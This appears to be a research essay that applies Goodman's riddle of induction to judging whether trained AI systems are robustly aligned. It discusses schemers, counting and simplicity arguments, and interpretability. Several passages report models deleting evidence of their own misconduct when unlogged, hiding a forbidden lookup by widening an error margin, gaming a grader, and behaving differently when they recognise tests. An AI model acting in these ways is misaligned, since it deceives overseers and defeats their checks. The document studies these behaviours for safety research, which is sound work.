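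W. V. Quine attributed our preference for "green" to evolution, which shaped human senses to notice properties that helped our ancestors survive. We therefore have some reason to trust the similarities that strike us as natural. David Lewis held that some properties are objectively more natural than others, regardless of what anyone's senses pick out. We can't infer much about a network's goals from either view. Training, not human evolution, determined what the network responds to, and a property can be perfectly natural in Lewis's sense without the network having learned it.

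Simplicity depends on the language used to state a theory, which is a problem for most people's first response to the riddle, that "all emeralds are green" is simpler. Scorzato gives an extreme example, in which he defines a symbol $\Xi$ so that all the assumptions of a theory, however bizarre, amount to $\Xi=0$, leaving the theory with one very short assumption. His solution requires a theory to list the quantities it assumes people can measure directly, and compares only formulations that predict measurements with the same precision. In general, nobody can measure $\Xi$ as a central value with an ordinary error bar, so the short formulation doesn't count as equivalent to the original.

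Even if this solves Goodman's riddle, it doesn't solve the assessor's problem, which is to predict what a system will do. Scorzato wants a rule that describes which theories scientists accept, and he denies that a solution to the riddle must show that those theories are likely to succeed in future.

Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, clarifies how much the choice of language can matter, though he doesn't claim to solve the riddle. Someone who has only the words "grue" and "bleen" needs a longer phrase for "green", which might make a hypothesis several times longer. But it won't change whether the length of hypotheses grows polynomially or exponentially with the size of the problem. So a goal with a separate exception for each of a million situations is complicated in any reasonable language, but a goal with the single exception "unless nobody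 is checking" need not be.

Norton (2004), *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, probably gives the most useful answer for trained systems. Goodman's argument needs a perfect symmetry, in which every statement about green has a counterpart about grue. Norton compares this to adding a constant to the gravitational potential everywhere in Newton's theory. The formula changes but all the motions stay the same, so physicists treat both formulas as descriptions of one field. If green and grue were symmetrical throughout science, he argues, the two claims about emeralds would probably describe the same facts too, so we wouldn't have to choose between them. In ordinary cases, some fact breaks the symmetry, and we can use that fact to choose.

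The base objective and its conditional rivals are an ordinary case in this sense, because they lead to different behaviour in some situations, and a network that switches goals under some condition must somehow detect that condition. Norton claims only that we are free to consider such facts, not that they always favour the ordinary hypothesis.

### The network has already projected something

An ideal theory of projectibility would tell people which hypothesis to project, but by the time an assessor examines a network, its inductive bias has already determined how it generalised. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) points out that a network with more parameters than data has infinitely many settings that fit the training set exactly but differ on other inputs. The architecture, the optimiser, the scale of the initial parameters and the stopping point determine which of these settings training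 reaches. Researchers can vary all of these factors and observe the effects, so part of Goodman's riddle becomes an empirical question.

Some doubt remains, because networks might have favoured ordinary goals in every experiment so far and still favour conditional ones from next year. An assessor can set that doubt aside, since it applies equally to any prediction based on past observations, including the prediction that gravity will continue. A more serious worry is that the networks in the experiments may not resemble the one under assessment.

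Networks don't always project what people would. Buckner describes a picture of a panda that a classifier labelled a gibbon with 99.3% confidence after researchers added a pattern too faint for people to notice. Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that such errors come at least partly from features that people can't perceive but that help classify new images. Many researchers had attributed the errors to overfitting, meaning that the network had learned accidental noise in its training set. In the 2019 experiments, classifiers trained only on manipulated images did well on new natural photographs. Removing the features that people can't perceive from the training images made classifiers harder to fool but less accurate.

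So these features support predictions about new cases, and may be projectible in Goodman's sense. Buckner leaves open whether they are real properties that people can't see or artefacts, like lens flare in a photograph. Either way, an assessor who thinks up rival goals in ordinary words would not list these features. But people can partly anticipate how networks classify images. Zhou and Firestone showed people nonsense images that fool classifiers, and for most of the images, people guessed the classifier's label at rates well above chance.

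### What does counting goals show?

The counting argument in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* concerned pseudo-aligned goals in general. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, applies it to schemers, which behave well in training to gain power later. A schemer can get high reward with almost any long-term goal, because behaving well now helps it achieve that goal later, whereas other systems need a fairly specific goal. There are therefore "more" schemers that get high reward. Carlsmith prefers a looser version, in which there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless something about training rules it out.

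In their AI Optimists essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't generalise at all. They describe a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. There are 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to answer the remaining problems is 19,999 raised to a power of nearly 100 million. Almost all of them are wrong, but the network still generalised.

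Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that fitted the training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data. These networks' parameters were usually quite close to those of the network produced by ordinary training, which scored 98.5% on new data.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when nothing favours any of them. The probabilities it gives depend on how one divides up the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a post from May 2026, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, a geometry puzzle about the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The probability is 1/3, 1/2 or 1/4, depending on whether "random" refers to the chord's endpoints, its position along a radius or its midpoint. The post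 still treats counting as some evidence, but weaker evidence the further the count is from how training works.

Hubinger, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, replied that the addition example relies on counting the wrong things. Suppose training picked a program of $N$ bits at random from those that fit the data. A rule that takes $k$ bits to specify leaves the other $N-k$ bits free, so $2^{N-k}$ programs implement it. A rule ten bits shorter has 1,024 times as many programs. Rules that memorise the training problems and answer the rest arbitrarily take many bits to specify, so counting programs predicts that networks *will* generalise. Steven Byrnes makes the same point in the discussion of the essay, where he calls counting and simplicity two sides of the same coin.

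This protects the counting argument from the parody, but the argument now depends on how many parameter settings lead to each goal, and Hubinger himself thinks nobody understands networks well enough to count those. One of the essay's authors doubted that reasoning about short programs transfers to neural networks at all.

Carlsmith replied that showing networks don't overfit isn't enough to be confident that training avoids schemers. He imagines a town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. Bob ate out on Saturday, and going by the number of restaurants, we would guess he had Chinese food. Last week Bob went golfing, although the town has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses, so the same kind of guess would have been wrong. One wrong guess is hardly a reason to be confident that he avoided the Chinese restaurants. Similarly, to be confident about schemers,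 we need to know which property training favours and that schemers lack it.

### How much a switch costs

If training favours simplicity, what does that imply about conditional rivals? A toy model gives different answers for two kinds of rival. Let a goal's prior probability halve with each extra bit in its description. First consider goals that consist of the base objective plus a switch: pursue $B$, but if trigger $t$ occurs, pursue $K$. Let $a$ be the number of bits it takes to have any switch at all. With $h$ for the prior probability of robust alignment and $c$ for that of these rivals taken together:

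$$\frac{c}{h}=2^{-a}\sum_t 2^{-|t|}\sum_K 2^{-|K|}\ \le\ 2^{-a}$$

Here $|t|$ and $|K|$ are the lengths of the descriptions. The inequality holds because each sum is at most 1 in any code where no description is the beginning of another. If describing a switch takes ten bits (an invented figure), all these rivals together have less than a thousandth of the base objective's prior, and the upper limit on what testing can show is at least 0.999.

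The calculation doesn't apply to schemers, because they don't need a switch. A schemer has one goal throughout and behaves well in training as part of its plan, so its description need not contain the base objective. If the base objective takes 50 bits and the extra machinery for scheming takes 20 (again invented), then by the same reasoning schemers could have up to $2^{30}$, or about a billion, times the base objective's prior. If the machinery takes 70 bits, they have at most a millionth of it. Nobody knows which is closer for a real network, so we can conclude very little about schemers from simplicity alone.

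The 2019 paper argued that the base objective is especially hard to represent when the system's inputs contain little information about it. Evolution, for example, would have had to give early humans an innate model of DNA. But a language model is trained on an enormous amount of text about what people consider helpful, so it can presumably represent something like that objective easily. On the other side, Byrnes argues that for very capable AI we should take the ability to plan and deceive as given, so deception would need little extra machinery. He grants that deception takes more computation than honesty, because the system must track both the truth and its story. Carlsmith thinks this extra computation matters more than the simplicity of a schemer's goal.

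Belrose and Pope add that networks are biased towards functions whose outputs change little when their inputs do, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it can get away with misbehaving. They also doubt that networks contain a separate component that holds a goal, and they put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1%. These considerations are reasonable, but the figure seems far too confident. It is unclear how strongly the bias they cite constrains a system that reasons at length before it acts.

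More broadly, they think training only has to produce systems that behave well in the situations those systems are likely to encounter. Such behaviour may be enough to support a claim about how often a system fails, but not a claim that it is robustly aligned.

### Goals that training has to reach step by step

Training changes a network in small steps, so the order in which it acquires goals and knowledge also matters. Carlsmith considers a model that learns to collect gold coins in separate training episodes. Before the model knows that other episodes exist, "get coins in this episode" and "get coins over all time" may earn the same reward. Developers can separate the two goals by offering the model more coins later in exchange for coins now, and training it not to accept. But once a model with the long-term goal understands that it is in training, it might refuse the offer to avoid being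 modified. An assessor should therefore ask whether the developer did this before the model understood that it was in training.

Carlsmith doubts that training could turn a model with only short-term goals into a schemer. For example, if a man mostly wants to spend time with his family soon, no tiny adjustment to his synapses seems likely to make him care mainly about the distant future. But Carlsmith doesn't rule it out, since people have had similar, mistaken intuitions about the evolution of eyes.

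### Experiments on which fitting rule wins

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) treats learning as compression. The preferred rule minimises its own length plus the length of the corrections that the data still require, so the preferred feature changes with the amount of data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that recognising cows by their grassy background takes 20 bits and leaves 0.1 bits of corrections per photo, while recognising their shape takes 120 bits and leaves none. The background rule gives the shorter total below 1,000 photos, and the shape rule does above that. But a rival objective that agrees with the base objective on every training case needs no extra corrections, so more data of the same kind will never favour the base objective over it.

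More varied training data can favour a general rule over a shortcut. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) gives an example using strings of up to four binary digits, where the correct answer is "yes" only for 01 and 0011. A program that lists those two strings can be shorter than one that checks for one or more zeros followed by the same number of ones, but it will wrongly reject 000111. Adding longer strings to the training data would lengthen the list but not the general rule. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) reports a similar result by Kawata and colleagues for transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. Low-diversity data favoured a shortcut based on position, while high-diversity data favoured a mechanism that looks up content and generalises. Their theory predicts a sharp transition between the two.

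For language models, much of the recent evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. Experts surveyed beforehand did not predict this. A model could fit the medical examples by learning to give bad medical advice or by learning to be harmful in general. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* that models can learn the narrow rule, but that the general one is measurably more stable and efficient. To get the narrow rule, the researchers penalised changes in the model's behaviour in other domains.

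This is some evidence that conditional behaviour is harder for networks to learn, and therefore that rival hypotheses in which the model switches behaviour have a low prior probability. A commenter on an earlier version of the work suggested that this is because a conditional policy has to link the model's behaviour to something in its input, while a change of personality applies everywhere. The commenter added that some personalities are themselves conditional, such as that of a model that games its training, which makes schemers the obvious worry here too.

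Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule in one such fine-tuning to see if the model would settle on a different solution. They found no strong runs that fitted the data as well while staying better aligned in general. They could also use the model's internal activity on particular questions before fine-tuning to predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found emergent misalignment much more brittle than earlier work implied. A few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once, but most of that effect came from differences in response length. If such a superficial property can change which rule a model appears to have learned, a bias measured on one data set may not hold on another.

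The experiment closest to the assessor's problem appeared in October 2026. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 120 small language models, each on one of four behaviours, such as mentioning goblins, flattering users or cheating on coding tests. Each model had the same system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's request) throughout training, so "do this always" and "do this under this prompt" fitted the data equally well. The researchers then tested the models under other prompts.

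Training did not consistently favour either rule. Behaviour learned under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely, while behaviour learned under some other prompts stayed largely confined to them. The researchers could partly predict which would happen by measuring, before training, how far a prompt moved the model's internal state from its state under the default prompt. Behaviour tended to spread less when this distance was larger, with an average correlation of 0.72 for one model family and 0.59 for the other.

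Zhao and colleagues also ran an intervention in which they first trained a model to respond under a playful prompt as it did by default, then taught it new behaviours under that prompt. They measured narrowness as the rate of a behaviour under the training prompt minus its average rate under other prompts. The first step cut narrowness from 26.0 to 5.6 percentage points for flattery and from 18.5 to about zero for cheating. Training the model to respond under the playful prompt as it did under other personas had a smaller effect.

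Good behaviour presumably follows the same pattern. If a developer does all its safety training in distinctive settings that look like tests, the good behaviour may stay confined to them, even if nobody intended a condition and the model has no plan. An assessor should ask which prompts and settings the developer used, and lower the prior for conditional rivals if they were varied and included ordinary use. Even then, behaviour can spread unevenly. In one of the same paper's tests, a model that had learned to accept every harmful request under its default prompt accepted only 26.2% when a prompt told it to refuse them.

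### From experiments to a prior

Evidence about inductive bias can raise the ceiling on what tests can show, which was 0.94 in the earlier invented example. If experiments showed that training produces conditional rivals only a tenth as often as the assessor had assumed, the prior for those rivals would drop from 0.02 to 0.002 and the ceiling would rise to 0.993. The assessor wouldn't need to list the rivals, because the experiments would apply to the whole class.

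This evidence confirms robust alignment in the weaker sense of "confirm", but only by making the alternatives less probable. It doesn't rule any of them out or show which goal this particular system learned, because a bias that makes conditional goals rare still leaves some networks with them.

Experiments of this kind provide a population to sample, which alignment testing otherwise lacks. Developers could train many small networks by the same method, in a setting where they can trigger the condition, and count how many switch goals. If none of 300 did, the rule of three would put the rate below 1% at 95% confidence. To justify a ceiling of 0.999 on the probability of robust alignment, starting from a prior of 0.3, they would need about 10,000 such networks with no switches, and an argument that the large system's training resembles that of the small networks.

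That argument is plausible for accidental conditions, like a prompt that always accompanied safety training. It is much weaker for schemers, because small networks that can't plan years ahead or understand their own training have no reason to scheme. Even if ten thousand of them generalised well, that would be little evidence about a system that can do both.

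## Whether evidence from inside the network confirms or only eliminates

Emeralds are green because traces of chromium or vanadium in the crystal absorb some colours of light and let green through. This process doesn't depend on the date or on whether anyone has looked at the stone. Someone who knows this has a better reason to expect the next emerald to be green than someone who has only counted green ones. Interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, might give an assessor the same kind of reason to trust a trained system.

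### The argument from mechanism

Suppose researchers open up the maze agent and find a group of units that responds to the outline of a door, whatever its colour, and steers the agent towards it. When they switch the group off, the agent wanders. When they feed it a false signal, the agent heads for a patch of empty floor. They can now predict that the agent will go to a yellow door, although no test maze had one. Their prediction rests on three premises:

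1. The mechanism produces the good behaviour in the tested cases.
2. It works the same way in untested cases, because it doesn't respond to anything that sets those cases apart.
3. Nothing else in the network overrides it in the untested cases.

Researchers can check the first premise by experiment and the second by tracing what feeds into the mechanism. This evidence may distinguish robust alignment from its conditional rivals, which a test record can't do. The rivals predict the same behaviour as robust alignment in every test, but they may predict different things inside the network.

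How much this helps depends on the rival. An agent that seeks doors but has a switch to some other goal contains the same door mechanism as an aligned agent, so finding the mechanism doesn't help tell them apart. A schemer, which works out good behaviour as part of a longer plan, might have no such mechanism. The earlier invented values were 0.3 for robust alignment and 0.02 for the conditional rivals, which can be split evenly between agents with a switch and schemers. If researchers would find the door mechanism half the time in an aligned agent or one with a switch, but only 5% of the time in a schemer, finding it raises the probability of robust alignment from about 0.938 to 0.965. Ruling out schemers would raise it only to 0.968, because the agents with a switch would remain.

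Finding a detailed representation of the base objective inside a network may not rule out a schemer. A schemer has to know what the developers want in order to fake good behaviour, so it and an aligned system might both have such a representation. Researchers also have to show what the network uses the representation for, which is harder than showing that it exists.

### Showing that nothing else takes over

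The premise that nothing else overrides the mechanism is a universal claim about everything in the network that the researchers haven't explained, much like the claim that a system has no diverging cases. The situations a system might meet have no obvious limit, but a network has a finite number of parts, all stored in a file, so a search of them could in principle finish.

Researchers call an explanation complete if it leaves out nothing that matters to the behaviour, and there are two common ways to measure this. One is to let the explanation stand in for the part of the network it describes and see how much of the performance survives:

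$$\text{completeness}=\frac{S_{\text{explanation}}-S_{\text{off}}}{S_{\text{full}}-S_{\text{off}}}$$

Here $S_{\text{full}}$ is the network's normal score, $S_{\text{off}}$ is its score with that part disabled, and $S_{\text{explanation}}$ is its score with the explanation in that part's place. If these scores were 90%, 50% and 86%, the explanation would be 90% complete. The other way is to keep the mechanism and ablate the rest of the network, which means switching the rest off or replacing its activity with something uninformative. If the behaviour persists, the mechanism is enough to produce it.

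Both measurements are averages over tested cases. Suppose the network has a second mechanism that takes over in one case in a million. An explanation that ignores it still gets at least 999,999 cases in a million right, and ablating it in ordinary tests changes almost nothing. A high completeness score, like a clean test record, can therefore miss the mechanism. To avoid this problem, researchers would have to account for the parts that stayed idle in every test and work out what would activate them. This is especially hard because networks seem to store more concepts than they have units, so a unit with a known function may also have an unknown one.

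In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) asks whether ruling out deception would require understanding 90% of a model, or 99%, or 99.99%. A commenter on the post estimated that no explanation so far accounted for more than something like 20–50% of the tiny part of a model it described. This estimate is one person's opinion, and the figure for a whole model would presumably be far lower.

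To get around the problem, another commenter suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and discard the rest. A deceptive mechanism in the remaining 0.1% could then never act, so nobody would have to prove that the unexplained part is harmless. But someone replied that today's explanations copy exact internal values from the model, and these could carry along things that nobody has understood. The understood part might also be a very long list of small rules, each sensible on its own, whose combined effects nobody could foresee.

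### Suppressing the signs of a test

Developers have made more progress in finding out whether good behaviour depends on the system recognising that it is being tested. They find internal activity that seems to represent "this is a test", suppress it, and run the test again.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the document it published about the model and its testing, reports a detailed experiment of this kind from 2025. The researchers chose 14 patterns of internal activity. Ten were features, recurring patterns that they had labelled by the texts that activated them, such as "fake or suspicious content" or "living in a simulation or dream". They got the other four by subtraction, for example by subtracting the model's activity on "The following is a real scenario" from its activity on "The following is a fictional scenario". They then pushed the model's activity away from one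 pattern at a time while it worked through scenarios that offered a chance to misbehave.

| Test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Misaligned actions normally | With one pattern suppressed | Claude Sonnet 4, unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tempting scenarios | 0 | 0–9%, depending on the pattern | About 11% |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 0 | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 0 | 0 | Not given |

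In one of the tempting scenarios, the model could delete evidence of its own misconduct while nobody was logging its actions. Normally it refused, without mentioning a test. With one pattern suppressed, it did its routine tasks and then deleted the evidence.

As a control, Anthropic suppressed ten random features with the same strength. The model then took no misaligned actions, so the effect probably doesn't come from disturbing the network alone. The research sabotage result is weaker evidence. By the rule of three, seeing no failures on 50 prompts is compatible with a failure rate of up to 6%, so one or a few failures after suppression could easily be chance.

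This experiment tests the rival hypothesis that the model behaves well only because it recognises tests. To see how strongly it counts against that hypothesis, let $s$ be the share of cases in which suppression really removes the recognition, and $m$ the model's rate of misbehaviour when it doesn't recognise a test. If it always behaves well when it does recognise one, the observed rate is:

$$r=s\times m$$

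An observed misbehavior rate of 9% could mean that suppression always worked and the model misbehaved 9% of the time, which would nearly eliminate the rival explanation. It could also mean that suppression worked in only 9% of cases and the model misbehaved whenever it did, which would confirm the rival explanation.

Anthropic found that suppressing any of the 14 patterns made the model say less often that it was in a test, but we can't infer $s$ from this, because a model can recognise a test without saying so. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review of a later model's system card, the blogger thezvi reports that suppression reduced that model's spoken awareness but had little impact on its unspoken awareness, although the results varied. If the same was true of Sonnet 4.5, $s$ may have been well below 1.

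Researchers could estimate $s$ by running the experiment on a model with a known switch. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes training models to act differently under evaluation. If suppressing the signs of a test makes such a model act as it does outside evaluation in nearly all cases, the method works on that switch, though perhaps not on one that developed naturally.

The rise in misbehaviour also has more than one explanation. The patterns might represent ethics as well as tests, so that suppressing them weakens both. Anthropic thinks this unlikely, given how it chose the patterns, but can't rule it out. Suppression may also have damaged the model's reasoning. When the model deleted the files, it didn't discuss the deletion, which is unusual when it misbehaves without interference. And even if the model's good behaviour depends on recognising tests, it need not be following a plan, since noticing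 a test might simply remind it of its principles.

When Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in longer simulated conversations, it mostly went along with harmful instructions rather than pursuing goals of its own. This is some evidence against the hypothesis that it was a schemer waiting for the tests to end, though a schemer might also follow instructions while it waited for a better opportunity.

Later cards report similar experiments. The card for Claude Opus 4.6, as quoted by thezvi, describes modest increases in cooperation with misuse and with harmful standing instructions, and gives two readings. The model might be more willing to help with misuse in real use than the tests suggested. Alternatively, suspecting a test might be part of how the model recognises a malicious request. In that case, it would be just as suspicious in real use, and the suppression had disabled a working safeguard. The model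 would behave differently with real malicious users under each reading, so a developer could test the two against each other.

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes suppressing three patterns of internal activity, which represented awareness of tests, sensitivity to monitoring, and behaving differently when unobserved. The control patterns were differences between harmless sentences, such as one about a train arriving and one about a train leaving. Suppressing the three patterns moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mostly cooperation with misuse, but had limited effects on power-seeking and self-preservation. No transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception, and the model still behaved better than the unaltered Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

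The Mythos Preview experiment used an early version of the model, and the result can change during training. When Anthropic repeated its 2025 experiment on an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, suppression had a much larger effect, and in some cases the model did worse than Sonnet 4 on the tempting scenarios.

If suppressing the models' recognition of tests worked reasonably well, these results make it unlikely that their good behaviour comes entirely from that recognition. They suggest that some of it does, but don't show what produces the rest. Anthropic wrote that it did not yet understand the underlying mechanisms, so even its best result only partly rules out one rival explanation and is not an argument based on how the models work.

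### Looking for hidden goals directly

An assessor can also search inside the network for the alternatives to robust alignment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes an AI investigator with a tool that translates the model's internal activity into short written descriptions. While auditing expenses in one task, the model noticed that two rules applied to the same receipt. It said in its visible reasoning that it would include both charges and note the overlap. At that point the tool produced the description "the grader likely won't care", although nothing in the task mentioned a grader. The model's final report counted the receipt twice and didn't mention the overlap.

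If the description is accurate, it supports a specific alternative to robust alignment, which is that the model was trying to satisfy a grader rather than the user. From the visible text alone, the model would have seemed careless.

Finding no such sign is much weaker evidence of good intentions. Claude Mythos Preview ran a database search that was too broad and saw an answer it had been told not to look up. It submitted the answer and widened the margin of error to avoid looking suspicious. Anthropic found that features for cheating and avoiding suspicion were active during the cover-up, but found no concerning features active when the model wrote the search. It took this as evidence that the search was an accident. That is probably right, but the inference assumes that an intention to cheat would have activated a feature someone had labelled as concerning, so it relies on the labels being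 complete in at least this respect.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) lists cases in which internal activity indicated that the model thought it was in a test, and it behaved well without mentioning this. In other cases, it apparently thought the environment was fake and took an unauthorised action anyway. A model that behaved well whenever it recognised a test wouldn't do that. These findings come from an early version, mostly from transcripts that monitoring had already flagged, so they are no basis for estimating how often a hidden motive accompanies ordinary good behaviour.

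A probe is a simpler tool, a small classifier that researchers train to recognise something, such as deception, from a network's internal activity. To train one to detect hidden goals, they need examples of models with and without hidden goals, and so far the only models certain to have a hidden goal are those in which somebody planted one.

As with auditing games, a probe's detection rate may therefore be higher for planted goals than for goals that arise in ordinary training. Nobody can measure the difference directly, because there is no independent record of the goals that ordinary training produced.

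A probe may pick up traces of narrow fine-tuning, and it may also respond to the subject of a text instead of the model's own state. Anthropic notes that its emotion probes respond to the emotions of any character in the text, including the user. A probe for hidden goals could likewise activate when a model summarises a spy novel.

Probes for evaluation awareness have the same validation problem, and results so far are modest. Anthropic built one for Mythos Preview from prompts that announced a test and prompts that didn't. It was noisy and agreed only weakly with the tool that translates activity into text. In Anthropic's 2025 work, an early version of Sonnet 4.5 answered each of the 100 tempting scenarios ten times. Among the answers that didn't mention a test, the features for test awareness predicted which were misaligned only slightly better than chance.

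Researchers can get some idea of how well a probe transfers by training it on goals planted one way, such as through documents, and testing it on goals planted another way, such as through demonstrations. If the probe is much worse at detecting the second kind, an assessor should expect it to do worse still on goals that nobody planted.

The bias may partly run the other way when we compare internal tools with conversation. A commenter on Nanda's post pointed out that companies put far more effort into making commercial models sound friendly than researchers do with experimental ones. Asking a model about its goals might therefore work well in experiments but badly on a commercial model, whose internal activity would be more reliable evidence than its answers.

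### The dispute over reliability

The hopeful view of interpretability is that it could make up for the weakness of testing. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei, who heads Anthropic, argued that developers can currently discover jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model past its safeguards, only by trying them. If developers could look inside models, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically. A similar argument applies to deception. A clever system can give whatever answers its examiners want, but faking its internal processes seems much harder.

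Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used to find this convincing. In 2025 he argued that the argument holds behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability can't meet either. The tools make errors, there is no ground truth to check them against, and showing that a network contains no deception at all seems extremely hard. He doubts that any current line of research will produce highly reliable safeguards for superintelligent systems, by which he means roughly a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He is less sure about what large numbers of AI researchers might discover.

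He still thinks interpretability is useful because it adds "de-correlated signal", meaning that its mistakes differ from those of other methods. As an invented example, suppose a behavioural audit misses 40% of hidden goals, and neither it nor an internal audit raises false alarms. If the prior probability of a hidden goal is 20%, a clean behavioural audit lowers it to 9%. If the internal audit also misses 40%, but independently of the behavioural audit, a clean result from it lowers the probability further, to 4%.

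The independence is unlikely to be complete. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that the card's evaluators came largely from the same model family as the model under test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The internal investigations of Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also used Claude models to examine the transcripts and group the findings. People reviewed the results, but both the behavioural and internal audits could still miss a motive that Claude models tend to overlook.

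Nanda's later statements are more hopeful about modest goals. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he calls himself a convert to probes and says that if the early stages go right, "we can be pretty confident this system isn't sabotaging us". In another part, reposted as *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he says he no longer expects interpretability to guarantee the absence of deception, and doesn't think anything else will either. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) explains that by December 2025 his team had stopped pursuing a complete understanding of models in favour of methods it could check on concrete tasks. One of its examples is the Sonnet 4.5 suppression work, where a simple technique did better than more complex ones.

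Amodei and Nanda disagree less than their titles suggest, because Amodei describes what interpretability could do if it succeeded, while Nanda forecasts how far it will get. So far, the evidence fits Nanda's forecast better, since the published experiments narrow down particular rivals and none comes close to explaining a whole model. But the pragmatic work he now favours won't establish the premise that nothing else takes over, because it no longer aims for a complete explanation.

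### What an internal finding would need to show

The 2025 suppression experiments are among the most careful published, and they meet only some of the conditions for an argument from mechanism.

| The finding would need to show that | An assessor could check by | Sonnet 4.5 suppression experiments |
|---|---|---|
| A known mechanism causes the good behaviour | Altering it and comparing the effect with random alterations | Signs of a test contribute; the main cause is unknown |
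| The mechanism doesn't depend on signs of a test | Tracing its inputs and varying those signs | Most good behaviour survived, if suppression worked |
| It predicts behaviour in new situations | Writing down predictions before running the tests | Not shown |
| Nothing else can override it | Explaining the rest of the network, or removing it | Not shown |
| The method works where the answer is known | Blind trials on planted mechanisms | Random controls only |
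| The result holds for the released model | Repeating the experiment on the final version | Yes |

Predictions made in advance would probably do the most to persuade outsiders. A commenter on Nanda's post doubted that anyone could convince others that an AI was deceptive using internal evidence alone, and the same doubt applies to a developer who claims to have found a good motive. But if the developer's account of the mechanism correctly predicts behaviour in a strange new test, where the listed alternative explanations predict something else, outsiders can check the prediction without trusting the tools used to inspect the network.

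Meeting every condition except the one about overrides would confirm robust alignment in the weaker sense, by making it more probable in a way that more tests of the same kind could not. It would not rule out the agent with a switch. To do that, an assessor has to rule out an override by every other part of the network that could change the output, so the last step is again elimination. But a list of the network's parts is better to work through than a list of possible goals, because the developer has a complete record of the parts, even if nobody knows what most of them do. For very small networks, researchers can sometimes check every part and turn their explanation of the network into a proof.

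## Proofs of alignment and the assumptions they need

A proof can settle infinitely many cases with a finite number of checks. For example, we know that the order in which we add two whole numbers never matters, although nobody has tried every pair. Researchers have proved some claims about alignment in a similar way. Each of these proofs depends on assumptions that exclude many rival goals before anyone runs a check.

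### A driving test for robots

Brown and three co-authors wrote *Value Alignment Verification* to design something like a driving test, a short list of questions that would guarantee the alignment of any robot that passed. In their setting, a human has a reward function $R$, which takes the place of the base objective. Let $V_R^*(s)$ be the most reward that any policy could earn from state $s$ onwards, and $V_R^{\pi}(s)$ what the robot's policy earns, with later rewards discounted. The robot is ε-aligned in an environment if:

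$$V_R^*(s)-V_R^{\pi}(s)\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every state } s$$

The claim is that the robot is aligned to within $\varepsilon$ in a single environment, and the alignment is exact if $\varepsilon$ is zero. The claim concerns the reward from the robot's behaviour, so nobody has to compare two goals directly.

Brown and colleagues assume that the robot is rational, meaning that it has a reward function $R'$ of its own and always takes an action that is best by that function. It might seem enough that $R'$ makes the human's favourite policy optimal, but that is too lenient. For a robot that gives every state a reward of zero, the human's favourite policy is optimal and so is every other policy, so the robot might do anything. They therefore look for reward functions whose optimal policies *all* suit the human:

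$$\text{ARS}(R)=\{R' : \text{OPT}(R')\subseteq\text{OPT}(R)\}$$

Here OPT stands for the set of optimal policies, and ARS for "aligned reward set".

To test whether a robot's reward function belongs to this set, they assume that both reward functions are weighted sums of the same known features, such as the colour of a square. Let $\Phi(s,a)$ list how much of each feature the robot would encounter, after discounting, if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and then followed the human's best policy. The robot passes if its weights $w'$ satisfy

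$$w'\cdot\big(\Phi(s,a)-\Phi(s,b)\big)>0$$

for every state $s$, every action $a$ that is optimal for the human there, and every action $b$ that is not. Each inequality confines the weights to a half-space, which is everything on one side of a plane. If they all hold, the robot loses reward by its own standard whenever it takes an action that is wrong by the human's, so none of its optimal policies includes such an action. The robot with zero reward fails, because zero is not greater than zero.

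Many of the inequalities are usually redundant. In one example, a robot has to cross an island to a green square worth 50 points. It loses 1 point for each white square of land it visits and 50 for each blue square of water. Two questions about which of two routes it prefers are enough to verify any rational robot here. The right answer to one shows that it would rather go to the green square than visit more white ones, and the right answer to the other shows that it would rather cross white squares than blue ones. A robot with all these rewards doubled, to 100, −2 and −100, would also pass, as it should, because it would make the same choices.

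Those two answers eliminate infinitely many rival goals without anyone having to list them. But this is largely because the choice of features had already limited the candidates to goals that combine attitudes to green, white and blue. "Reach the green square unless nobody is watching" is not such a combination, and a robot with that goal could answer both questions correctly. Brown and colleagues point out that the features can be very complex, and that a neural network could even learn them, but the tester still needs the right ones. The robot must also answer truthfully, and a scheming robot would claim to prefer the dry route whatever it was planning.

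### Two environments that stand for all the others

*Value Alignment Verification* also has a result that doesn't need the assumption about features. Two test environments are enough to verify ε-alignment in every environment with the same states and human reward, even if the available actions, their effects and the starting points differ.

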